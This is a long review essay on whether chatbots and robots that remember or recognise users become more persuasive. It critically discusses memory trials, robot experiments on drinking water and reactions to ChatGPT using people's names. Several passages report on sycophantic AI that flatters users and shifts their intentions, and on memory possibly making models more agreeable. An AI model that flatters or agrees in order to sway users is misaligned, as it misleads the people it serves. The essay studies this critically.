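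The other explanations depend much less on how much effort remembering takes. People notice their own name whoever typed it. Consistency should apply just as much with an AI, because the pressure on Priya comes from her own words. The inference that an informed source gives better advice may even be stronger for a machine, since software can easily keep complete records and a human adviser forgets things. The explanation based on favours applies only in part. Remembering a birthday is hardly a favour from software that never forgets, but finding the right part for someone's underwater camera is still useful help. Social habit should be strong in quick exchanges and weaken when people stop to think about what they are talking to.

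In interviews, many users don't seem to stop and think about what a chatbot's memory means. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), who talked to a chatbot about grief for a father, took it as understanding when the chatbot connected new feelings to earlier conversations. Almost everyone in those interviews reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Users interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) described a companion app's memory as part of what made them feel "seen", and some told it more than they had intended. These are self-reports about disclosure from people who chose to keep using such products. They show that memory can feel like regard even when it takes the chatbot no effort, but not how often it does or whether it makes anyone more compliant.

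### Tests with current models

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested something close to remembering with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked 407 people in the UK for their occupation or field of study and their hobbies. The participants then read about a fictional city at risk of flooding, where experts recommended a budget to cover the risks of a new barrier. An assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same arguments with everyone. With half of the participants, it named their background, said it would base its explanations on it, and drew analogies from it. With half, it praised their questions and added emojis.

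The plain assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant mentioned people's backgrounds, their confidence in the experts shifted about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, and praise had about the same effect. An assistant that did both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, so decisions hardly differed.

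The 7-point losses are uncertain. The study could reliably detect only effects about a third larger, and the losses were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and readability. The references to people's background added about 21 words but no new information about floods, so they may simply have diluted the argument.

Trust did not rise either, which counts against the idea that an assistant seems more competent when it shows that it knows the user. But such an effect would have been hard to detect here, because someone's job or hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. The experiment is also a weak test of whether recognition makes people pay more attention, since participants had to ask the assistant a set of questions and were presumably reading the answers already. Repeating it with a question on which the personal facts matter would be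 more informative.

Sun and Wang (2025) tested compliments in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral, and it either shifted towards their opinion or kept giving both sides. Praise increased people's sense that they were dealing with a social being from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and people who felt this more strongly also trusted the chatbot more. But people found the praising chatbot less authentic when it adopted their views (3.55) than when it kept giving both sides (4.03). They found the neutral chatbot more authentic when it adopted their views.

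Sun and Wang suggest that the effects of friendly signals add up until people begin to question the machine's motives. If so, Priya might accept her name or a mention of the wedding, but become suspicious of a message that combined both with an offer "meant for you in particular". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the flattering chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 for warmth and praise. In the flood experiment, praise and personal references did less harm together than either did alone.

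An AI that agrees with people can change what they intend to do, even without recognising them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI that excessively agrees with or flatters its users. They found that people who discussed a real past conflict with such an AI became surer they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. So if a memory feature also makes an assistant more agreeable, the agreement alone could alter behaviour.

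### Why recognition puts people off

Three kinds of discomfort are easy to confuse. Reactance is resistance to pressure, so it requires a request or advice, and it should ease when the message leaves people free to refuse. Privacy worry is about how the sender got the information and who else has it. It can arise without a request, and it should ease when the source is obvious. The sense of being watched is about what the sender will record next. It can increase compliance while it lasts, as when Howard's students bought more cookies with the professor standing there, but it also gives people a reason to leave or hide things. Some users of AI companions delete conversations to control what the AI "knows" about them, according to *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*.

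Pressure from a chatbot can cause reactance without any recognition. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine plans such as ordering a burger and then had a chatbot advise against them. When it said bluntly what they should not do, people were angrier, felt that it threatened their freedom more and were less inclined to follow the advice than when it made a polite suggestion. (They also found the polite chatbot dull.)

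Recognition could add to such pressure. "You told me you were learning for the wedding" reminds Priya of her commitment, but it also makes refusing look like going back on her word. It could therefore produce either consistency or reactance, perhaps depending on the wording around it. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it less threatening and was associated with higher compliance.

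The first good evidence that personal details can backfire came from a study of marketing emails, *Getting too personal* (2008). White, Zahay and colleagues asked undergraduates how likely they were to click on the emails, but did not measure actual clicks. Some emails contained only a name and home town, while others mentioned things like the reader's taste in books or cooking. Highly personal emails provoked reactance when they did not explain how the details related to the offer, mainly among people who saw little use in the service. White told the University of Illinois News Bureau, in *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*, that this happened even though the students had volunteered the information.

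In *What's in a "Name"? Impact of Use of Customer Information in E-Mail Advertisements* (2012), Wattal, Telang and colleagues analysed how over 600,000 customers behaved in response to more than 10 million emails from a website. Customers responded badly to greetings with their name but well to emails that featured products matching their tastes without drawing attention to the match. *Dear (insert company name), personalized emails don't impress customers* (2012), a summary from Temple University, reports that 95% of customers responded negatively to named greetings and 98% responded positively to matched products. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how the greeting changed each customer's behaviour. The estimate was below zero for 95% of them, possibly only just, which does not mean that 95% complained or unsubscribed.

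These results are hard to square with those of Sahni and colleagues, who found that names increased opening and reduced unsubscribing. Part of the difference may be the position of the name, since only a name in the subject line can attract a reader before the email is open. Fear of fraud may also have been greater in the earlier period. Wattal and colleagues point out that many people were wary of phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted company, and it is reasonable to be alarmed when a stranger knows your name. The randomised experiments deserve more weight on the average effect of a name, because the model may not have accounted for every other difference between emails with and without a greeting. The contrast between announced and unannounced use of information is more useful for thinking about AI. Customers may not have known that the product emails drew on their data, so they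 got a better offer without a reason to worry.

### ChatGPT starts using people's names

On 19 April 2025, NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* reported that ChatGPT was addressing some people by name although they had never told it their name. One developer called this "insanely creepy" and was looking for a way to turn it off. Another user said it felt like "a weird invasion of privacy". The cause was unclear, but some users suspected ChatGPT's new memory feature. OpenAI had extended the memory to all of a user's past chats on 10 April, at first only for paid accounts, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025).

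In an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Stop using my personal name*, a user reported that ChatGPT had begun using their name in conversations and in the code and documents it produced. The name had apparently been taken from the billing account. The user found no setting to prevent this and asked whether credit card and phone numbers would be next. When asked how to disable the feature, ChatGPT replied "Great question", followed by the user's name.

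Nobody in these reports was under pressure to buy or do anything, so reactance does not explain the reaction well. Worry about privacy does, because people could not tell how ChatGPT had learned their names. The names were hardly secret, but users had given them to a billing system and then saw ChatGPT use them in conversation. The forum complaint is also partly about quality, since a stray name in a document is an error whether or not it is unsettling.

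We don't know how common the reaction was. People who like hearing their name, or who don't notice it, have little reason to post about it. Neither source shows that anyone used ChatGPT less or cancelled a subscription, and the forum writer added, "I love your product." The episode shows that being named by an AI can disturb some people even when the information is trivial.

### When to expect agreement and when resistance

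Recognition should put people off less when it's clear how the AI knows about them. Priya told the assistant about the wedding herself, so she would know where a reminder in the same chat came from. If the service had found the wedding in her email, the same reminder would first make her wonder how it knew. But an obvious source is not enough, given that White's students objected to seeing details they had supplied. They also wanted to know why those details were in the message.

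The effect of recognition depends on whether it fits the question and the moment. A remembered fact should help when it changes the right answer, as a wedding date can change which course to take, and should do nothing or some harm when it is irrelevant, as a hobby was in the flood experiment. AI companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found even accurate memories unwelcome when these did not fit their mood or situation. They also distinguished between using a memory and announcing it. Announcing a memory is probably worth the risk only when the user would otherwise wonder about the answer, or when the point of the conversation is to revisit the past.

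Familiarity seems to reduce the harm from recognition more reliably than it creates a benefit. In Wattal and colleagues' study, greetings by name drove away people who did not know the company but did not affect past buyers. Some people remain uneasy even with a chatbot that presents itself as an acquaintance. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared ways of presenting a chatbot. Some participants liked the continuity of the familiar version, but others disliked knowing that it kept their answers, especially when the conversation turned to emotional topics.

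Who gains from the request should matter a lot, but none of these experiments varied it while keeping the recognition the same. The closest evidence is the finding that people minded personal details less when they wanted the service. Priya has no reason to question the assistant's motives if it mentions the wedding to remind her to practise, but if it does so to sell her another year, the mention may look like a sales technique and no longer flatter her. One participant in the interviews about empathy felt manipulated in roughly this way when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration but did nothing about the problem behind it.

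This protection works only if users notice who gains. They are most likely to ask when a stranger uses their name in an advertisement, and least likely when a recommendation comes from an assistant they have used for a year. They told it about the wedding themselves and its earlier advice about it was good, so they are unlikely to ask whether the company earns a commission on the course it recommends.

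## Do people comply more with a robot that refers to what they said or did?

Some of the most direct tests of whether recognition increases compliance used robots, which usually asked people to drink water. People drank more when a robot referred to what they had said or done. However, these robots also differed from the others in ways unrelated to recognition, and drinking water requires no real sacrifice.

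### The robot and the water glass

*In the same boat* (2021) reports an experiment in which a robot advised 80 people and showed in several ways that it could see and follow them. They complied more when it referred to their shared surroundings and to the earlier conversation. Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions* (2018), describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

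A small humanoid robot introduced itself, asked participants for their names and offered them a glass of water. It explained why drinking water is healthy and asked how much they drank each day. It then led them through some arm raises and five squats and asked, "Aren't you thirsty?" Jensen recorded how much each person drank and whether they drank when prompted. There were four versions of the robot, each tested on about 20 people if the groups were equal.

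| Version | What the robot did | Water drunk, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Followed a fixed script | |
| Face tracking | Turned its head to follow the person's face | No significant difference |
| References | Commented on the weather and on how much water was left in the glass, pointed to the jug, and fitted its reply to how much the person said they drank | 75 ml more |
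| All cues | Did all of this and also corrected people during the exercises, for example by telling them to raise one arm a bit more | 83 ml more |

An operator, not the robot, judged how much water was left in the glass and passed this on to the software. This method, called Wizard of Oz, is common in robot research. Like the pupils whose trainee teacher had written down their names, participants only had to believe that the robot was paying attention.

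The references had their clearest effect on the question about thirst. The odds of drinking at that point were about 20 times as high with the references version as with the plain one, and 11 times as high with all cues. (The thesis prints the first coefficient as 30.2, but the standard error and p-value beside it fit 3.02, which gives the figure of 20.) Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they make differences look larger than percentages do. If a third of people had drunk with the plain robot, odds 20 times as high would mean that about 91% drank with the references version. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, but even its lower end would mean about 65%, which is still a large effect. The result would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Jensen made on behaviour.

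The amounts are less certain. The interval for the 75 ml increase runs from about 9 to 140 ml. An experiment with this much random variation could reliably detect only differences of about 94 ml or more, and both differences it found were smaller. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, so the true increase may well be smaller.

Face tracking did little for compliance, but people rated the face-tracking robot as more charismatic and more fun to exercise with than the plain one. They also said they had tried harder to do the exercises accurately. In the face-tracking group, people who drank more also felt more watched, had less fun and found the robot less charismatic. This fits the earlier suggestion that feeling watched can increase compliance while making the encounter less pleasant, but it is only a correlation within a group of about 20. These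 results suggest that people's ratings of a robot are a poor guide to whether they will do what it asks.

### What else could have made people drink?

The most obvious problem is that the robot's remark about the glass was also a prompt to drink. The robot told people their glass was still full at about the moment it asked whether they were thirsty, so they may have responded to a stronger prompt rather than to being noticed. A fairer comparison would have given the plain robot a second reminder that did not depend on the glass, such as "There is plenty of water here."

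The plain robot also asked people how much they drank, then told everyone, "You should try to drink more", including those who already drank plenty. The references version praised people who drank more than 1.5 litres a day and criticised only those who drank less. Part of the difference could therefore come from people's annoyance that the plain robot ignored their answers. Howard's second cookie experiment, which had no neutral greeting, has the same weakness.

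Exercise may have contributed to the result for the version with all cues, because people who are told to squat lower have more reason to be thirsty. It can't explain why the references version did almost as well, since that version gave no corrections. At the first prompt, only people who met the version with all cues were significantly more likely to drink, with odds about four times as high. If that prompt was the opening offer of a glass, it came before any corrections, so they can't be the reason. Head tracking and pointing may work better together, or the difference may be due to chance.

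The experiment also involved little remembering. The robot mostly showed that it could see the room. Before the question about thirst, it referred to what people had told it only when it replied immediately to their answer about daily drinking. A closing remark depended on how many exercises they had completed, but it came after the prompts had ended.

A companion experiment in the same journal issue comes closer to testing remembering. A robot gave health advice to students and university staff. One version only gave advice, another also referred to something mentioned earlier in the conversation, and a third added signals of empathy. People drank significantly more when the robot used the additions, and the researchers concluded that both made it more persuasive.

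The empathy result makes the remembering result harder to interpret, because referring to an earlier conversation also sounds friendly, and the friendliness alone may explain the effect. Robots have also got people to drink more water by claiming expertise, which involves neither warmth nor recognition. Many kinds of persuasive message seem to increase how much water people drink in a laboratory.

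### Robots that remember people

Most experiments on memory in robots have measured what people think of the robot. In another of Jensen's experiments, a robot gave instructions for building a Lego figure and asked all participants whether they liked playing with Lego. Near the end, one version of the robot recalled their answer and asked whether the activity had been fun or, if they had said they disliked Lego, whether it had been fun anyway. This version also commented on the weather.

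People rated it 0.87 points more social and 0.63 points more interactive on seven-point scales, but no more competent, reliable, knowledgeable, intelligent or engaging. The similar competence ratings are slight evidence against the idea that recognition makes a source seem better informed. But this is a weak test, because knowing whether someone likes Lego doesn't help a robot explain where the bricks go. The flood experiment, in which an assistant mentioned people's hobbies, was a weak test for much the same reason.

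In other studies, some of them with children, robots met the same people repeatedly. *In the same boat* and Jensen's thesis both draw on this research. According to Jensen, Leite and colleagues found in 2017 that a robot was more likable when it remembered things from earlier conversations. Jensen also cites Ahmad and colleagues, who reported the same year that a robot which adapted to past interactions increased engagement, judged from signs such as gaze and facial expressions. Jensen's own Lego experiment measured engagement with a questionnaire and found no such effect.

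These results concern liking and engagement, so they do not show whether a child would do more of what the robot asked. Some also do not isolate the effect of memory. Jensen points out that researchers have sometimes called engagement "sustained" because it did not fall over several sessions, without comparing the robot with one that had no memory. Children might have stayed just as interested in a robot that did not remember them.

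People don't always welcome accurate reminders of what they did, such as losing the last three rounds of a game. Jensen cites work by Kipp and Kummert in which a robot drew on records of how people had performed in a game. The work suggests that robots should use such statistics sparingly, because they can make people think less of the robot.

One trial did link recognition to shopping. Shiomi, Ishiguro and Hagita (2008) put a guide robot in a Japanese shopping centre for 25 days. It identified repeat visitors by electronic tags they had agreed to carry, and tried to build rapport over several meetings while giving directions and information about shops. An operator helped it understand speech. Of 235 people, 63 (about 27%) went shopping on the basis of what the robot had told them.

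This is the nearest any of these robots came to influencing what people buy, but we can't tell from the figure how much recognition mattered, because no other group received the same information from a robot that treated them as strangers. People who sign up for a tag so that a robot can recognise them are probably keener on robots than most shoppers, and the information itself may have been useful. Jensen similarly criticises research on robots that remember people they have met, finding it unclear how the memory itself affected the interaction. The centre could have tested this by having the robot recommend the same shops to all tagged visitors but greet a random half of them as if for the first time.

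### Being addressed by name

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people online to imagine an unfamiliar robot telling them to follow it out of a burning building, hand over some identification, or unplug another robot's internet cable. For each request, participants ranked six messages by how well each would persuade them to comply. The messages included a plain repetition of the instruction, a statistic and a statement that a colleague had already complied. Half the participants saw messages that addressed them by name.

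With a name, the average rank of the colleague's example rose from 2.79 to 3.39, where 6 was the most persuasive, and the average ranks of the other messages fell. That fall doesn't show that names make those messages less persuasive, because participants had to put all six messages in order. The average rank across the six is always 3.5, so when one message rises by 0.6, the other five must fall by an average of 0.12 each. The experiment can show that a name changes which message people prefer, but not whether it makes them more likely to comply.

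Even the preference for the colleague's example is less certain than its reported significance suggests. The test statistic is too large for groups of 25 people. It makes sense only if the researchers counted each person's three rankings as if they came from three people, which exaggerates the evidence. Some participants also disliked the message about a colleague, and one called it "overly personal and creepy".

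Weerawardhana and colleagues also show that compliance depends heavily on the request. In a separate survey of 50 people, 94% said they would follow the robot in a fire, 32% would unplug the cable, and 26% would hand over identification. Several of those who would follow it said they had no better option, so their compliance did not require much trust. The water experiments used a request that few people have reason to refuse, so a cue that makes someone take another sip might have no effect when the robot asks for a document or a payment.

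### Robots with lines from a language model

*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot becomes more persuasive when it responds to people's feelings. A small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed students about how they study. It told them that lack of sleep harms academic performance and that they should keep to two to four cups of coffee a day. With some students, the robot followed a neutral script. With others, software identified the emotion in the student's last answer, and the robot used a matching version of its next line. ChatGPT had written these versions in advance, because generating them live took more than ten seconds and often changed the meaning of the line.

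This is a borderline form of remembering, because the robot showed that it had taken in how a student felt but did not need to recall any fact about them. Students rated the responsive robot as more empathic and more capable of having thoughts and feelings, but agreement with its views on sleep and caffeine hardly differed between the groups. The paper reports one significant increase, in agreement that moderate caffeine can help, but gives a p-value of 0.158, which is not significant by the usual standard.

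Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone a drink. About 54% of the students who had met the responsive robot chose one with caffeine, compared with 27% of those who had met the neutral one. One would expect the opposite if responding to feelings made the advice more effective, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and one coffee is compatible with the advice. When asked about their plans, however, about 30% of the students who had met the responsive robot said they would change how they study, compared with none of the others.

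The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect. The main analysis covered 34 students, 19 with the responsive robot and 15 with the neutral one. Buracchio and colleagues removed three students because the robot had misread their emotions too often. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether accurate responses work, but it leaves out the kind of misreading that will sometimes happen in a real product.

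Better language models remove the delay that forced these researchers to prepare every line, and they give a robot far more to draw on. *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent's knowledge affects its persuasiveness in conversations meant to motivate people to do physiotherapy. Such knowledge could make an agent more persuasive by improving its arguments, whether or not people feel recognised.

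### From robots to text chatbots

Of the robot behaviors tested, references to earlier talk apply most easily to a chatbot, which can make them in text and has a complete record of the conversation. A chatbot can't point at a jug, follow someone's face or remark on a glass it can't see. *In the same boat* changed words and gestures together, so its result does not show how well the words would work without a body. The companion experiment isolates the references to earlier talk more closely, but a robot was physically present there too.

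A robot's body probably also matters because of the setting that comes with it. Someone sitting opposite a robot in a university laboratory cannot easily leave, knows that researchers will see whether they cooperate, and already has water on the table. Someone reading a chatbot's message at home can close the chat, and has to go to the kitchen to get a drink. People may apply the same social habits to computers in both settings, but acting on them takes much less effort in the laboratory.

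Lab results don't always carry over to other robots, let alone to chatbots. Persuasive lines that had worked in the laboratory did not necessarily work when a service robot drove around a public space offering people water. Cues may also change each other's effects, and a commercial chatbot is likely to combine a name, a memory and some praise in a single message. Fischer, Langedijk and colleagues (2020), who examined whether the effect of a robot's jokes and toasts depends on where it is looking, note that very few studies of persuasion test how several factors work together.

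Most of the robot encounters were brief, and a talking robot must have been new to many participants. People may pay close attention to a robot's remarks because they have never met one before, in which case the effect should fade. But short experiments might also underestimate the effect of a long acquaintance, because remembering what someone said last month is much more impressive than remembering what they said five minutes ago. Trials of chatbots over several days can begin to separate these possibilities.

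Showing close attention also raises expectations. In another of Jensen's experiments, a mobile robot guided 51 people around an office-like space to collect items for a table. When it adjusted its directions to their movements, with phrases such as "more to the right", they found hidden objects about six seconds faster. But they rated it as less credible than a robot that only gave the location, even though similar feedback had made the exercise robot seem more trustworthy. Slower participants also rated the attentive robot lower, while ratings of the other robot hardly depended on speed. Jensen explains this by saying that a robot that seems to follow what people are doing also takes on responsibility for the result.

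The same could happen with a chatbot that mentions a user's earlier purchases before recommending a new one. If it mentions that Priya speaks Spanish and then suggests a Portuguese course for complete beginners, she may blame it more than she would blame one that had no information about her. Jensen also warns that people may overestimate what an attentive machine can do. Someone who sees a chatbot recall a small detail correctly may assume that it has also checked the price, the refund policy and whether a cheaper course would do.

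## Does a chatbot that remembers its users get more of its advice followed?

Judging by the trials so far, a chatbot that remembers its users probably doesn't get much more of its advice followed. The most direct evidence is a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. People clearly noticed when a chatbot with memory tailored its replies to them, but they felt no closer to it and were hardly more willing to take its suggestions. The trial could have missed small effects, and nobody in it bought anything. Memory may also have an indirect effect, because it makes some models more likely to agree with the user.

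### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording their main questions and planned analyses in advance. Participants first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, politics, hobbies, goals and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a chatbot, which differed in the information about the user included in the model's input.

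| Version | Day one | Days two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Nothing |
| Memory | Nothing | A summary of all earlier conversations |
| Survey | A summary of the questionnaire answers | The same summary |

Each day, participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as their boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the versions. If more of the people who disliked one version had quit, that version would have looked better than it was.

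The chatbot was instructed to show what it knew through its suggestions and never to say that it had a summary. For example, it should recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study, not announce that the user likes quiet places. The trial therefore tested remembering and content tailoring together. At the end, people still rated the memory and survey versions as much more personalised than the control (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey), so the weak results elsewhere can't be due to people missing the difference.

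Each day, the researchers asked people to choose one of seven images showing how close they felt to the chatbot. Over the five days, closeness averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. It rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. A company that introduced memory and saw new users warm to its chatbot over a week might therefore credit the memory, even though they would have warmed to it anyway.

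### Ten good uses for a paperclip and ten bad ones

After the last conversation, participants had to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised ten cents for each valid use, plus $2 if the whole list was valid. Participants who got stuck could open an assistant window with 20 suggestions. Half were plausible, such as scratching lottery tickets or resetting a router. The researchers classed the other half as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

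Everyone received the same prewritten suggestions, so tailored content can't explain any difference in how many suggestions people accepted. The task tests whether five days with a chatbot that remembers you makes you more willing to accept an assistant's advice on something unrelated. The table shows how many more suggestions people accepted, on average, than those who had used the control version.

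| | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible suggestions | 0.12 more (d = 0.05) | 0.17 more (d = 0.07) |
| Plausible suggestions | 0.48 more (d = 0.17) | 0.28 more (d = 0.10) |

The differences for impossible suggestions, which the researchers had planned to test, could easily be due to chance. The memory group's increase for plausible suggestions has a p-value of 0.027, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. For example, 20 independent tests with no real effects have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

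Even if the increase is real, it is half a suggestion out of ten, worth about five cents to the participant. Accepting a good suggestion is also sensible, and if memory had made people gullible, they should have accepted more of the bad ones too. The increase might just mean that more people in the memory group opened the window.

The measure of bad suggestions is slightly imprecise because some of them could work. One was to use a paperclip as a compass needle, which is possible if the paperclip is straightened and magnetised. Participants also had a strong reason to leave out doubtful uses. If everything else on a list was valid, a bad entry would cost $2 and a good one would earn ten cents, so adding a use was worthwhile only if the participant was at least 95% sure of it. Everyone received the full $4 in the end. Some money therefore appeared to be at stake, but it was a reward for accuracy,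 and participants never had to decide whether to spend their own.

### Why advice was less welcome on the first day

After each conversation, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, agreement was 0.34 points lower with the memory version than with the control, and 0.39 points lower with the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be reactance, since a chatbot that seems to know someone before they have built any rapport could come across as presumptuous.

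This explanation doesn't work for the memory group, because on the first day its chatbot had no information about its users. Its advice was almost as unwelcome as that of the survey version, which could draw on a questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the two versions shared a set of instructions, which is a more likely cause. These told the model that it had the user's personal context and that very few of its replies should be generic. On day one, the memory version had to personalize its replies without any such context, which may have led it to guess or to give oddly narrow advice.

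The printed instructions for the personalised versions also include a line telling the model to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions. The printed instructions for the control don't, although according to the paper every version received a change of this kind after a pilot study. If the control really lacked the line, it may have given more emotionally charged advice, which people may have felt more inclined to follow.

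The chatbot's knowledge of the user could still have done some harm in the survey group. The best estimate of that harm is the difference between the survey and memory groups on day one, which was only 0.05 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points of harm to 0.2 points of benefit. There was no sign of resentment in the other ratings either. People in all three groups found the chatbot's behaviour about equally appropriate, and at the end they did not find the personalised versions creepier.

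Advice uptake then rose in every group, and fastest with the survey version. The published estimates imply that by day five the gap had shrunk to about 0.2 points for the survey group but was still about 0.25 points for the memory group. By then, the memory version had summaries of four conversations. Its users were also slightly less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

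On the measure closest to following advice, the chatbot that remembered its users did slightly worse. That doesn't show that memory caused the difference, because the chatbots' instructions also differed on all five days. A fourth group, using a chatbot with the personalised instructions but an empty memory throughout, could have separated the effect of memory from that of the instructions. Participants planned a difficult conversation on the last day, and the researchers could also have asked them a few weeks later whether they had gone through with it.

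### What a trial of this size can rule out

The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.30, but ended up with about 330. For impossible suggestions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of memory runs from a d of about -0.1 to 0.2, which excludes an effect of 0.30 but not one of 0.15. For closeness, the interval runs from about 0.2 points lower with memory to 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale.

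These limits are wide by commercial standards. In the invented experiment with Priya's language service, adding her name raised renewals from 10% to 11%, a useful gain, but a d of only about 0.03. A trial would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a d of 0.1. The results are good evidence against a few days of being remembered giving a chatbot strong influence over people, but they provide little evidence about whether it could slightly increase sales.

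The trial also couldn't test whether memory keeps people using a chatbot for longer, which is one of the main ways it might make money. Participants earned $20 an hour and had to come back every day to stay in the study, so their return doesn't show whether they liked being remembered. Ordinary users can leave, and if memory makes them stay longer, they will receive more advice and more offers, even if they are no more likely to accept each one.

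### People may tell it more

The clearest sign that memory changed behaviour is that it led people to reveal more about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to split participants' messages into single statements and count those that disclosed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the participant. The count rose over the five days in every group, but about 60% faster in the memory group than in the control group. The additional disclosures in the memory group were mainly opinions and experiences.

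Over the whole trial, the count averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 with the control. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052), and the faster growth comes from another exploratory analysis. Human raters checked the method on only 65 messages, though the model's output matched their ratings about as well as their ratings matched each other.

The groups gave similar ratings of how intimate their conversations were, how much they had disclosed overall, and how comfortable they were with having disclosed it. People may share more without feeling that the conversation has become more intimate, for example by giving updates when a chatbot brings up yesterday's argument with a sister.

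If people really do say more to a chatbot that remembers them, its memory helps it gather more to remember. The chatbot could learn much more about someone this way without that person feeling any closer to it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that remembers

A longer and larger trial also found that memory had little effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. For a randomly chosen half, the model received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and how strongly the model acted like a friend by joking, displaying emotion and showing interest in the user. They set the strength by adjusting the model's internal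 calculations, which was more precise than using written instructions.

People could tell whether the chatbot remembered them, rating it an average of 83.6 out of 100 on this with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, or on their wellbeing after a month. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points out of 100, and increased the impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points. The friendly manner had a much larger effect on the friend-or-tool rating, at 14.5 points.

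The closest measure of advice uptake was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Reliance was about 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics, and about 3 points higher with the friendlier models than with the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues describe memory's effects as mostly null, though some measures of the relationship improved.

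They suggest that a friendly manner may create an illusion of being remembered, which would leave real memory with less to add. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the friendlier models seemed about 13 points more personalised than the colder ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because real memory raised the rating by about 50 points. Researchers studying recognition still need to allow for it, since some people will feel recognised by a chatbot that is merely warm.

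In a test much closer to spending, participants in the same trial discussed with the chatbot every week whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. They also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to carry on with the study. Kirk and colleagues left these results for a separate paper. The donation results could show whether a chatbot that remembers people persuades them to give more of their own money, which neither trial's published results show.

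### Promising to remember, and remembering the body

In both trials, the chatbot had a real memory, and people noticed it while using the chatbot. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* tested the effect of telling people at the start whether the chatbot would remember them. Over two days, participants talked either to a "friendly companion" that promised to remember them or to a "friendly stranger" that said it would not. They answered questions about hobbies and tastes on one day and about loneliness and lost relationships on the other.

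When loneliness was the first topic, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion. When hobbies came first, that difference was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more and were keener to continue. This suggests that people welcome a promise to remember more once they have shared something harmless, and that opening a sensitive conversation with such a promise may be unwise.

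The effect may not come from memory alone, since the chatbots also described their relationship with the user differently, and the companion displayed the previous day's conversation above the new one. Neither chatbot gave advice, so the experiment can't show which one's advice people would have followed. But it suggests that what Akbulut and colleagues found may not extend to chatbots that announce their memory, because theirs never said it would remember anything. People might welcome such a chatbot less at first, particularly when they come to it with a problem.

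A chatbot can also remember things that its users never told it. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a stress-management chatbot that could draw on sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring they wore. Another 30 used a chatbot that had only summaries of past conversations. Over four weeks, each group had about 13 sessions, in which the chatbot could recommend short coping exercises.

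The second chatbot hardly ever showed that it remembered anything, recalling an earlier technique in 2% of sessions and an earlier event in 0.5%, so this was not really a comparison between two kinds of noticeable memory. The chatbot with ring data mentioned people's activity in 72% of sessions and their sleep in 68%. Its users were three times as likely to praise its personalisation (44% against 14%), but the two groups rated the recommendations about equally.

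Average stress scores fell by 14% with the ring data and by 4% without it, but the difference was not significant. The group with ring data also started with slightly higher stress, so it had more room to improve. More importantly, Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people at random. Two flyers advertised the study, and one offered the chance to try a smart ring, which may have attracted people who like tracking their bodies. The researchers did not record whether anyone did the exercises, so the results can't show that the ring data led more people to follow the advice.

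### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

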